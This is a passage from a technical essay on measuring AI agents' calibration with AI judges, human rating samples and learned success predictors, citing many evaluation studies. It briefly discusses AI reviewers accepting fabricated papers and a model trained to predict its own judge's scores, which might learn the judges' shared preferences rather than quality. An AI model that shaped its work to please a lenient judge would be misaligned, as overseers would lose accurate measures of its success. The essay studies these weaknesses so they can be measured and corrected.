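$$\underbrace{\bar c - p}_{\text{true overconfidence}} = \underbrace{(\bar c - p')}_{\text{measured with the judge}} + \underbrace{(p' - p)}_{\text{the judge's leniency}}$$

An evaluator who has only the judge's verdicts can measure how far the agent's predictions are from those verdicts, but not how far the verdicts are from actual success. The second gap can be large, as when AI reviewers accepted fabricated papers. Calibration to the judge is the right target only when the judge's verdict is what matters, for example when a company publishes every report its judge passes and wants to predict how many it will publish.

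The judge's leniency can also depend on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a model's answers the same and changed only the example verdicts shown to the judge. When most of the examples were acceptances, the model's measured accuracy rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, although the judge's agreement with people did not improve. An agent's measured overconfidence would fall by the same amounts. Examples that were mostly rejections did not produce a matching fall in measured accuracy. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge's individual verdicts remained unreliable. The researchers tested only one answering model with one judge.

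### Mistakes that the agent shares

An AI judge's mistakes are most misleading when the same work fools both the judge and the agent. Here are 100 invented attempts by an agent that predicts a 90% chance of success for work that looks right and 10% for everything else. The human verdicts in this example are always correct.

| The work | Attempts | Agent's prediction | Judge passes | People pass |
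|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks right and is right | 50 | 90% | 45 | 50 |
| Looks right but is wrong | 30 | 90% | 27 | 0 |
| Looks wrong and is wrong | 20 | 10% | 2 | 0 |
| All attempts | 100 | 74% on average | 74 | 50 |

The judge wrongly passes 29 attempts and wrongly fails 5. The next table compares it with a judge that makes the same number of each mistake but makes them at random, regardless of how the work looks:

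| | Judge with shared mistakes | Judge with random mistakes | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0 | 24 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

When the judge shares the agent's mistakes, the agent looks perfectly calibrated, although its true Brier score is no better than if it always predicted 50%. A judge that makes random mistakes also hides the agent's average overconfidence, but it passes 58% of the attempts that the agent rated at 10%, so the problem still shows up in ECE. Random mistakes lower AUROC and shared mistakes raise it, as with faulty coding tests.

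The method used to score answers and the method used to estimate confidence can share a bias. Some automatic scores compare the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, and one common score of this type favors short answers. A common estimate of a model's confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the words it wrote, so longer answers get lower confidence. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that this shared bias made an answer's length alone look competitive with other measures of confidence. When AI judges decided which answers were correct, length ranked last among those measures. The AI judges avoided this bias, but they may share others with the agent, especially if both are language models with similar training.

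### Why more judges may not help

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote of nine would correct most of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how often the errors of nine AI judges coincided on 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For $k$ judges with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

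$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51, so they were wrong on 15% of these 341 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one item that all nine got wrong.

Using a judge from a different company might reduce the overlap in errors, but the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. The first paper used multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The second used datasets of preferences between answers, where there are fewer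 ways to be wrong. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a second company's judge will catch the first one's mistakes.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

People can measure the judge's leniency by rating a small sample of the same attempts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method for combining many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. For success rates, the evaluator takes the judge's pass rate on all the attempts and adds the average difference between the human and AI verdicts on the attempts that both rated:

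$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

Here $f$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the human one, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

Suppose the judge passes 70% of 1,000 attempts. People rate a random 100 of the 1,000 and pass 55, while the judge passes 70 of the same 100. The corrected success rate is 70% + (55% − 70%) = 55%. If the agent's mean prediction is 75%, the correction raises its estimated overconfidence from 5 percentage points to 20.

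The method makes no assumption about why the judge is wrong, so it works for shared mistakes too. But the correction is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 100 attempts. If people and the judge both rate $n$ attempts, and the judge alone rates another $N$, the 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{s^2_f}{N}}$$

where $s^2_{f-y}$ is the variance of the difference between the two verdicts and $s^2_f$ is the variance of the judge's verdicts. The 100 human ratings alone would give 55% with a margin of 9.8 points. The judge improves on this only if it usually agrees with people about individual attempts. The totals of 70 and 55 don't show whether it does, because different patterns of disagreement can produce them:

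| Disagreements on the 100 shared attempts | Margin of error | Margin with a weighted judge | Human ratings that would be equally precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reject 15 that the judge passed | 7.6 points | 7.1 points | about 190 |
| People reject 20 that it passed and accept 5 that it failed | 9.8 points | 8.6 points | about 130 |
| People reject 30 that it passed and accept 15 that it failed | 13.2 points | 9.7 points | about 100 |

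In the last row, the basic correction is less precise than the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by weighting the judge's verdicts by how well they predict the trusted labels. The third column uses this weighting, and the last column shows how many human ratings would give the same precision on their own.

Even the best judge in the table helps less than 100 extra ratings would. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, as may be the case with the newest models, adding the judge can't help more than doubling the number of human labels would. Dorner and colleagues found that the savings in human labels were even smaller in practice.

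The attempts that people rate must also be chosen at random. In the first row of the table, all of the judge's mistakes are attempts it wrongly passed. If people checked 100 attempts the judge passed, instead of 100 chosen at random from all attempts, they would reject about 21, and the same formula would give a success rate of 49% instead of 55%. An evaluator can check suspicious attempts more often only if they record each attempt's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it.

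Very small samples are risky even when they are random. The statistical tool in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) requires at least 15 human-labelled items before it reports results based on a judge, but with only 15 ratings, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about 25 percentage points.

The same correction works for the Brier score, which is also an average. In the example with shared mistakes, the Brier score is 0.09 with the judge's labels and 0.25 with people's, so a random sample rated by people would show an average difference of about 0.16 to add to the judge-based score. ECE is harder to correct because each bin needs its own human sample. If 100 human ratings fall evenly into ten bins, each bin has only ten, and its success rate could be wrong by about 30 percentage points.

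### The correction on real human preferences

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested these methods on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. They used 1,401 comparisons, each between Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. For each of 1,000 random samples, the researchers gave each method the users' choices for 10% of the comparisons and checked the results against all the users' choices.

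A 90% interval should contain the true rate in about 90% of samples. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected interval never contained it. With the weighted correction, the interval contained the true rate in close to 90% of samples for all six combinations.

However, its intervals were 27 to 30 points wide on average. The usual formula gives a width of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human choices alone, so these judges saved no human work. The judges were also weak. The best combination scored 0.46 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. This score is $1 - a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the rates of wrong passes and wrong failures.

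### Comparing two agents

An evaluator could also measure a judge's error rates once and use them to correct the results for every agent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with the correction used for faulty coding tests, which divides by $1 - a - b$. But the judge may be better at recognising one agent's mistakes than another's.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a large difference of this kind. Two AI judges marked answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the same scale from 0 to 1, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen's answers but only 0.09 when judging Gemma's. Gemma was actually the more accurate model:

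| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Weighted correction, with a separate human-labelled sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made the comparison worse, because dividing by a small $1 - a - b$ magnifies any mismatch. Estimating the rates from a separate sample for each model gave the right winner but exaggerated the difference. If both models had made the same success predictions, Mistral's uncorrected verdicts would have overstated Gemma's overconfidence relative to Qwen's by 17.5 points. A claim that one agent is better calibrated than another therefore needs human ratings of both agents' work.

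### Overconfident judges

Some evaluators ask the judge for a confidence level with each verdict and send only the low-confidence verdicts to people for review. This works only if the judge's confidence is well calibrated. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that the judges they tested were much less accurate than their stated confidence implied. If a judge gives 95% confidence to 800 verdicts and is right on 80% of them, an evaluator who accepts them all will expect 40 mistakes and get 160.

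Recalibration can lower the judge's confidence, but it needs human labels. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence hadn't tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. If people review only the cases where the judge's confidence is low, they miss its high-confidence mistakes, so they also need to review a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

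### Training a model to predict its judge

A model can learn to predict how a judge will grade it. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, call their training method Self-Evaluation Elicitation. The model answers a request, then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that the judge will give the answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the answer without seeing the predictions. Training then alternates between two steps:

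1. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for good answers and accurate predictions. Answer quality makes up 70% of the reward and closeness to the judge's scores 30%.
2. The researchers replace the model's predicted scores with the judge's actual ones and train the model on the result. They adjust it only on the score digits, which keeps this step from directly training the answers. They also choose examples from across the whole range of scores, because otherwise the model would see mostly middling ones.

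Zhang and colleagues repeated this cycle 15 times with the same 160 prompts, which is less data than many training methods use. But the model wrote eight answers per prompt in each cycle, so the judge scored about 19,200 answers. The researchers compared the result with a version that used only the first step and about 5,000 prompts. Afterwards, two judges that had played no part in the training also scored the answers.

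The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on two collections of user requests. Zhang and colleagues call this measure calibration, but it is not ECE. It measures how close the predicted scores are to the judge's, with 1 for an exact match:

| Requests and judge | Before training | First step only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, GPT-5.4 (used in training) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
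| HelpSteer2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| WildBench, GPT-5.4 (used in training) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| WildBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| WildBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The rise from 0.63 to 0.73 means the typical error fell from roughly 1.8 points to 1.3 on the ten-point scale. In one example, a user asked why the browser window in Anki, a desktop flashcard program, kept closing. The untrained model suggested clearing cookies and disabling browser extensions. It predicted a helpfulness score of 8, but the judge gave the answer a 2. The trained model's answer was mediocre too, but it correctly predicted the judge's score of 5.

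The untrained model predicted scores well above chance, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that it already had most of this ability. That is weak evidence, because judges give mostly middling scores, so a model that predicted the average score for every answer would also beat random guessing.

### Do the judges recognise quality or share preferences?

The improvement under Claude and Gemini shows that the model learned more than GPT-5.4's particular scoring habits. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence of a general notion of quality, but other explanations are possible. Two of the five scores, complexity and verbosity, describe an answer rather than measure how good it is. The untrained model also tended to overrate its answers, so simply predicting lower scores would bring its predictions closer to those of any strict judge. Lower predictions can't explain all of the improvement,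 because the trained model's predictions were accurate for both high and low scores.

AI judges may also share preferences that people don't have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with specialised judging models and found that the judges agreed with each other more than with human raters. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors, even when given instructions meant to prevent them. The judges in this study were harsher than people, so an agent trained to predict their verdicts could underestimate how likely people are to judge its work a success.

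The same work lists several possible causes, including similar training, an overly literal reading of the criteria, and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. Its data can't distinguish among them. If unwritten conventions are the cause, the judges may be able to assess quality well enough but lack information about what these raters wanted.

Zhang and colleagues had no human ratings of the trained model's answers, and they trained each version only once. A stronger test would use answers on which AI judges agree with each other but not with people. If the model's predictions matched the people's ratings, that would be evidence that it recognises quality. If they matched the judges' ratings, the model would have learned the judges' shared preferences, and its predictions could keep looking accurate even if more AI judges were added.

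## Learning from testable tasks and applying it where there are no tests

An evaluator may have thousands of labels for an agent's bug fixes and exam answers but none for its reports. If successful attempts differ from failed ones in ways that a program can measure, a predictor could learn those differences from the labelled tasks and then estimate the chance of success on the unlabelled ones. This predictor learns from outcomes that tests or reference answers can settle, whereas a model trained on an AI judge's scores learns to predict that judge's judgments. The approach works only if the same measurable differences separate success from failure in both kinds of work.

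### From token probabilities to a confidence score

Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) introduced in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, looks for these signs in the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own tokens (words or parts of words). It has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the software saves the token probabilities from every step.
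2. For each step, HTC calculates a few statistics, such as the average probability and how much it varies from token to token.
3. HTC summarizes the whole attempt in 48 numbers, or features. Nineteen describe how the probabilities change, 14 describe the first and last steps, ten describe how steady the probabilities are, and five describe the attempt's length and the number of tokens per step.
4. A logistic model gives each feature a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1.

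$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)}}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_{48}$ are the features. HTC fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to attempts with known outcomes. Suppose the only feature that mattered was the largest drop in average token probability from one step to the next. With a weight of −8 and a constant of 1.5, an attempt with a largest drop of 0.05 would get a confidence of 75%, and one with a largest drop of 0.25 would get 38%.

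Zhang and colleagues chose such a simple model because labelled attempts are expensive, and neural networks made larger and less consistent errors with only 100 to 400 of them. HTC doesn't work with models whose providers withhold token probabilities. At the time, these models included Anthropic's Claude.

### How much HTC improves on stated confidence

The table shows results on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE). The middle method takes the average token probability in the last step and corrects it with temperature scaling.

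| | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.454 | 0.656 |
| ECE of last-step probability, corrected | 0.071 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| ECE of HTC | 0.068 | 0.102 | 0.031 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.655 | 0.593 | 0.614 |
| AUROC of HTC | 0.752 | 0.706 | 0.644 |

HTC learned from labels, unlike stated confidence, so the corrected last-step probability is the fairer comparison. HTC's ECE is modestly lower than that method's on SimpleQA and GPQA.

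The large improvement on HLE comes mostly from learning that the agent nearly always fails. The reported Brier scores suggest that only about one attempt in ten succeeded. Always predicting 10% would then give a Brier score of 0.09, the same as HTC's, and HTC's AUROC is only slightly better than that of stated confidence. Temperature scaling did badly on HLE because, in its usual form, it can lower a high confidence towards 50% but never below. HTC can go below 50% because of its constant $b$, and a simple Platt curve has a similar constant.

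Errors in the labels also limit how precisely we can interpret these results. The labels came from an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which compared each answer with a reference answer and agreed with human experts 90% to 95% of the time on a sample. If it wrongly passed 5% of the incorrect answers on HLE, the recorded success rate would be more than 4 percentage points too high, a larger error than HTC's ECE of 0.031. Judging a report is much harder when there is no reference answer to compare it with.

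### Applying the predictor to other questions

Zhang and colleagues also trained HTC on one set of questions and applied it to another without further training. This table compares the transferred predictor with one trained on the new questions:

| Learned on | Applied to | ECE, transferred | ECE, trained on the new questions | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, trained on the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
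| SimpleQA | HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The first two transfers worked as well as training on the new questions. In the last one, the predictor ranked the attempts just as well, but its probabilities were about 50 percentage points too high. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to different patterns of reasoning in multiple-choice and open questions. The unchanged AUROC suggests a simpler explanation, that the predictor had learned its constant term from questions the agent usually answered correctly.

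That kind of failure is fairly easy to repair. A person could rate a random sample of the new work, and the evaluator could adjust $b$ to match the success rate. Fifty ratings would estimate a success rate near 50% to within about 14 percentage points. But adjusting $b$ doesn't help when the ranking fails too. A predictor trained on SimpleQA with all 48 features had an AUROC of 0.473 on competition mathematics, slightly worse than chance.

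Zhang and colleagues trained a "General Agent Calibrator" on seven question sets combined and applied it to 165 GAIA tasks. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a predictor trained on GAIA itself and 0.382 for the uncorrected last-step probability. They see this as a step towards a universal reliability layer for agents.

The evidence that the predictor transfers to GAIA is limited. Without having seen GAIA's labels, it had an AUROC of 0.647, below the 0.686 of the predictor trained on GAIA, and its Brier score of 0.245 was only slightly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. With 165 tasks in ten bins, even perfectly calibrated predictions could have an ECE of 0.08 to 0.10 by chance, so the difference between ECEs of 0.118 and 0.142 is hard to interpret. GAIA also has reference answers, so the result doesn't show how well the predictor works when success is a matter of judgment.

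### Training an agent's stated confidence on outcomes

Hathidara trained the agent itself to state better probabilities instead of adding a separate predictor. After each action, the agent states its confidence $c$ that the whole attempt will succeed. When the attempt ends, every step gets the attempt's label $Y$ and a reward of $1 - (c - Y)^2$, which is 1 minus the step's Brier score. As with Brier's rain forecasts, the expected reward is therefore highest when the agent states the true chance of success, $p$. If that chance is 30%, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 30%, 0.70 for stating 0% and 0.43 for stating 90%. With a reward based on the plain distance, $1 - |c - Y|$, the average would be highest for stating 0%.

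Hathidara trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. The labels came from the agent's six attempts at each task. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the reward, and the agent's success rate did not drop.

Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement comes from learning the average success rate. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only about 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts went on longer. Before training, the agent's confidence averaged 47.5%. An agent that always stated 6% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about 0.05, close to the trained agents' 0.044 to 0.054.

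The actual training reward also differed slightly from the formula above. One version added $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, which is largest at 50%, to keep confidence away from 0 and 1. Expected reward is then highest at $c = (p + 0.2)/1.4$, which is about 19% for a step with a 6% chance of success. This probably explains why the agent trained with this version still stated 16% confidence on average.

The agent did get better at ranking. In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79.

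### Why the step number can predict success

In a separate experiment, Hathidara trained agents on recorded attempts from three environments and compared their confidence with a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output:

| AUROC | ALFWorld | TextWorld (text games) | WebShop (a simulated shop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before training | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
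| Stated confidence after training | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |

The simple predictor won in two of the three environments because an attempt stops when it succeeds, while a failing one can continue until it runs out of steps. Suppose successful attempts take 10 steps and failed ones take 50. Every step after the tenth then comes from a failed attempt. A predictor that lowers its confidence at each step would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it would assign the same confidence to successful and failed attempts at step 5.

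Training added information beyond this pattern. After Hathidara removed the effects of step number and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811, while the untrained confidence was near chance.

Task difficulty can have a similar effect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.50 because every attempt gets the same prediction.

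AUROC within tasks therefore measures how well the agent predicts the outcome of a particular attempt, and Hathidara's training did not clearly improve it on ALFWorld. The agent had instead learned to recognise earlier which tasks it was likely to fail. On TextWorld, within-task AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.07, but Hathidara could not determine whether the calibration reward or more consistent formatting caused the gain.

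Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied much larger collections of coding attempts and found that the early turns of an attempt did little to predict whether it would succeed. In a collection of 80,036 attempts, each task's past failure rate gave an AUROC of 0.945 across tasks. A predictor that read the current attempt reached only 0.54 within tasks after five turns and 0.65 after twenty. In another collection, of 67,074 attempts by a stronger model, the predictor stayed at chance throughout the first twenty turns.

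Knowing which tasks are hard helps a user choose which reports to check, but not which of two drafts of the same report to use. In simulations with a fixed budget, stopping attempts early increased the number of solved tasks only when AUROC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Zhang and colleagues used one attempt per question, so their results can't separate knowing which questions are hard from knowing which attempts at the same question are better.

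### Reading success from inside the model

As a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers. These internal representations may contain information about success that doesn't show in the model's words or token probabilities. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, tested two ways to use them:

- *Latent Trajectory Dynamics* measures how much the representation changes between the task description, the reasoning, the action and the feedback, and summarizes these changes in 28 features.
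- The *Action Representation Probe* takes the representation at the end of each action, averages these over the attempt and compresses the result to 64 numbers.

In both cases, a logistic model trained on labelled attempts turns the numbers into a probability of success. The researchers tested three small open models on Bash, SQL and Python tasks that programs could check. In all nine combinations of model and task type, one of the two methods had the best AUROC and Brier score. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the action probe reached an AUROC of 0.842 on SQL, compared with 0.743 for HTC.

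The internal methods had the lowest ECE in only three of the nine combinations. On Python tasks with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a predictor based only on average token probability had an ECE of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, so it did little more than predict the average success rate for every task. The action probe had a higher ECE, 0.040, and a much more useful AUROC of 0.784.

Mammen and colleagues trained and tested each predictor on the same type of task, so their results don't show whether the predictors transfer to other types. They also made only one attempt per task, so it is unclear how much of the signal reflects task difficulty. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that similar probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 after a single round in some settings of TextCraft, a text game. Difficulty may explain part of that result too. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts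 at the same coding task, early predictions from internal representations were weak.

Better evidence for transfer comes from robotics. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trained predictors on the internal representations of a model controlling a robot, using three of six manipulation tasks, and tested them on the other three. Across all 20 possible splits, the average AUROC on the unfamiliar tasks was 0.81. But these manipulation tasks are much more alike than fixing a bug and writing a report.

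A few labels from the new kind of work may help more than many from elsewhere. In *Claim Laundering* (2026), a study of models that trust false records of success, a probe trained on ten labelled phone tasks predicted the outcome better than the model's own final score did. The paper recommends training such detectors on labelled examples that represent the agent they will monitor, not on mismatched artificial ones.

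### When the same sign means the opposite

Long attempts are a common warning sign in coding. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed attempts were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. A predictor trained on such data would learn to predict a lower chance of success for longer attempts. In writing or research, a long attempt may instead mean that the agent checked its sources and revised its draft.

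Here is an invented example in which the meaning of length reverses:

| Length of attempt | Coding tasks that succeed | Predictor's confidence | Reports that raters accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| 60 steps | 30% | 30% | 80% |

If half the attempts are short and half are long, the predictor is perfectly calibrated for coding, with an AUROC of 0.75. For reports, its ECE is 0.50 and its AUROC is 0.25, so a user would do better by reversing its ranking. Its Brier score rises from 0.185 for coding to 0.435 for reports. Its average overconfidence is still zero, because it predicts 55% on average and raters accept 55% of reports, so resetting the constant to match the acceptance rate would change nothing.

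Even within coding, a longer attempt can be a sign of either failure or success. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. For every agent, failed attempts were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took 44.0 steps on average and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. Agents take longer on hard tasks and fail at them more often, but on a given task, the agents that take more steps tend to succeed.

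The relationship between success and the token probabilities that HTC uses could also reverse. On factual and scientific questions, higher probabilities in the last step went with success. In creative writing, Sui and Tutone and colleagues report opposite results, so a predictor trained on exam questions might give a dull story a high chance of success.

None of these studies applied a predictor learned from testable tasks to work whose quality people had to judge. Whether the approach works for reports, research or fiction is still unknown.

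Researchers could test whether success prediction carries over from testable tasks to reports by training a predictor on coding and exam questions. They would then apply it unchanged to reports and compare its predictions with the verdicts of randomly chosen raters. It would need to beat both a constant prediction of the average acceptance rate and a predictor based on length alone. Testing it on several reports written for the same request would show whether its predictions track the quality of the draft or only the difficulty of the request.

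An evaluator can check a transferred predictor for a large reversal with far fewer ratings. In the invented example, 20 ratings of short reports and 20 of long ones would measure the 50-point difference in acceptance to within about 27 points, which is enough to show that the predictor has the order backwards.

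## Whether unclear success criteria make agents more overconfident

If vague criteria themselves made agents more overconfident, a predictor trained on coding tasks would be too optimistic about reports. Comparing agents' overconfidence on work that a program can check with overconfidence on work that people must judge doesn't isolate this effect. The two kinds of work also differ in difficulty, success rate, wording and the number of wrong labels, and researchers often test different models on them. Any of these differences could change the measured overconfidence.

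Coding tasks don't always have clear success criteria either, because hidden tests can enforce requirements that the task description leaves out. OpenAI says this happens because the descriptions were originally notes between developers, who often settled the details in long discussions.

### Hard tasks produce overconfidence even when the criterion is clear

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. The models' confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, getting 58.6% right. On science and reading questions, which were much easier for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have found it in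 people too.

Logic and reading questions differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the correct age. The researchers calculated the actual probability from US government life tables.

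| | Within 1 year | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 34.2% | 80.5% |
| Actual probability | 9.6% | 92.0% |
| Overconfidence | 24.6 points | −11.5 points |

This criterion is completely clear, yet overconfidence fell by 36 points from the hardest version to the easiest. The actual probability of success rose by 82 points, while stated confidence rose by only 46.

If an agent's confidence followed a straight line through those two results, it would be underconfident by 6 points on coding tasks where it succeeded 80% of the time, and overconfident by 16 points on reports where it succeeded 30% of the time. Difficulty alone would have produced this 22-point difference, but a researcher might attribute it to vague criteria.

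The effect was much weaker in the five models sold as reasoning models. For every 10-point drop in the best achievable probability, their overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points on average, compared with 7.3 for the other six. At one extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed as the task became harder.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found a similar lack of sensitivity in three older models. With ordinary prompting, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 90% of the time on high-school biology, with an ECE of 2.3%. On expert-level physics, it was right 29% of the time, with an ECE of 55.6%. In the paper's comparison with an earlier psychology experiment, people adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the questions more than the models did.

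### Misjudged performance or a different criterion

An agent can also look overconfident because it and the evaluator have different criteria in mind. Let $\bar c$ be the agent's average confidence, $p_A$ its success rate by its own reading of the task, and $p_E$ its success rate by the evaluator's reading. Then

$$\underbrace{\bar c - p_E}_{\text{measured overconfidence}} = \underbrace{(\bar c - p_A)}_{\text{misjudged performance}} + \underbrace{(p_A - p_E)}_{\text{difference over the criterion}}$$

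Suppose an agent's confidence averages 85%. It succeeds on 75% of its attempts by its own interpretation of the success criterion, but on only 45% by the evaluator's. Measured against the evaluator's judgments, the agent is overconfident by 40 percentage points. It overestimates its performance by 10 points even by its own interpretation, and the other 30 come from the evaluator interpreting the criterion more strictly. If the evaluator were more lenient than the agent, the difference in interpretation would reduce the measured overconfidence and could hide the agent's overestimate of its performance.

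The 30 points can still be the agent's mistake if the request obviously had more than one reading, because a well-calibrated agent would then have lowered its confidence. Telling the agent to look for bugs might reduce the 10 points, but reducing the 30 requires a clearer request or a question to the user.

Evaluators usually know the 85% and the 45%. To estimate the 75%, they could ask the agent to write down, before it starts, what a successful result must contain. Someone who hasn't seen the evaluator's criterion or the agent's confidence would then judge the finished work against that description. With 100 attempts, the estimate would be uncertain by about 8 points either way, so the evaluator could barely tell whether the agent had misjudged its performance.

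This method has two weaknesses. Writing down a criterion might make the agent notice the vagueness and change its prediction, so a comparison group should make predictions without writing one. The agent could also choose a very easy criterion, such as "the report has a conclusion". Raters could mark the criteria that no reasonable user would accept, and the evaluator could report those attempts separately.

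### The same patches under two standards

One way to isolate the effect of the success criterion is to change only the standard and keep the work the same, as METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, did with coding patches. In *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 patches written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it.

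On average, the share of patches that maintainers would accept was 34.9 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. METR's figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers would have accepted about 23%. An agent that gave every attempt a 70% chance of success would therefore be overconfident by 12 points if success meant passing the tests, and by 47 points if it meant acceptance by maintainers.

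METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. That seems reasonable, because when maintainers looked at failing patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch for only one task.

The maintainers were also strict or inconsistent with human work. They reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this, the difference between the share of patches that passed the tests and the share that maintainers would accept fell to 24.2 percentage points. Because the sample of human patches was small, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points either way, which would put the adjusted difference anywhere from 16 to 30 points.

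The raw figure is the right one for predicting whether these maintainers will accept a patch, but the adjusted figure better shows how far the agents' work fell short of what people had written.

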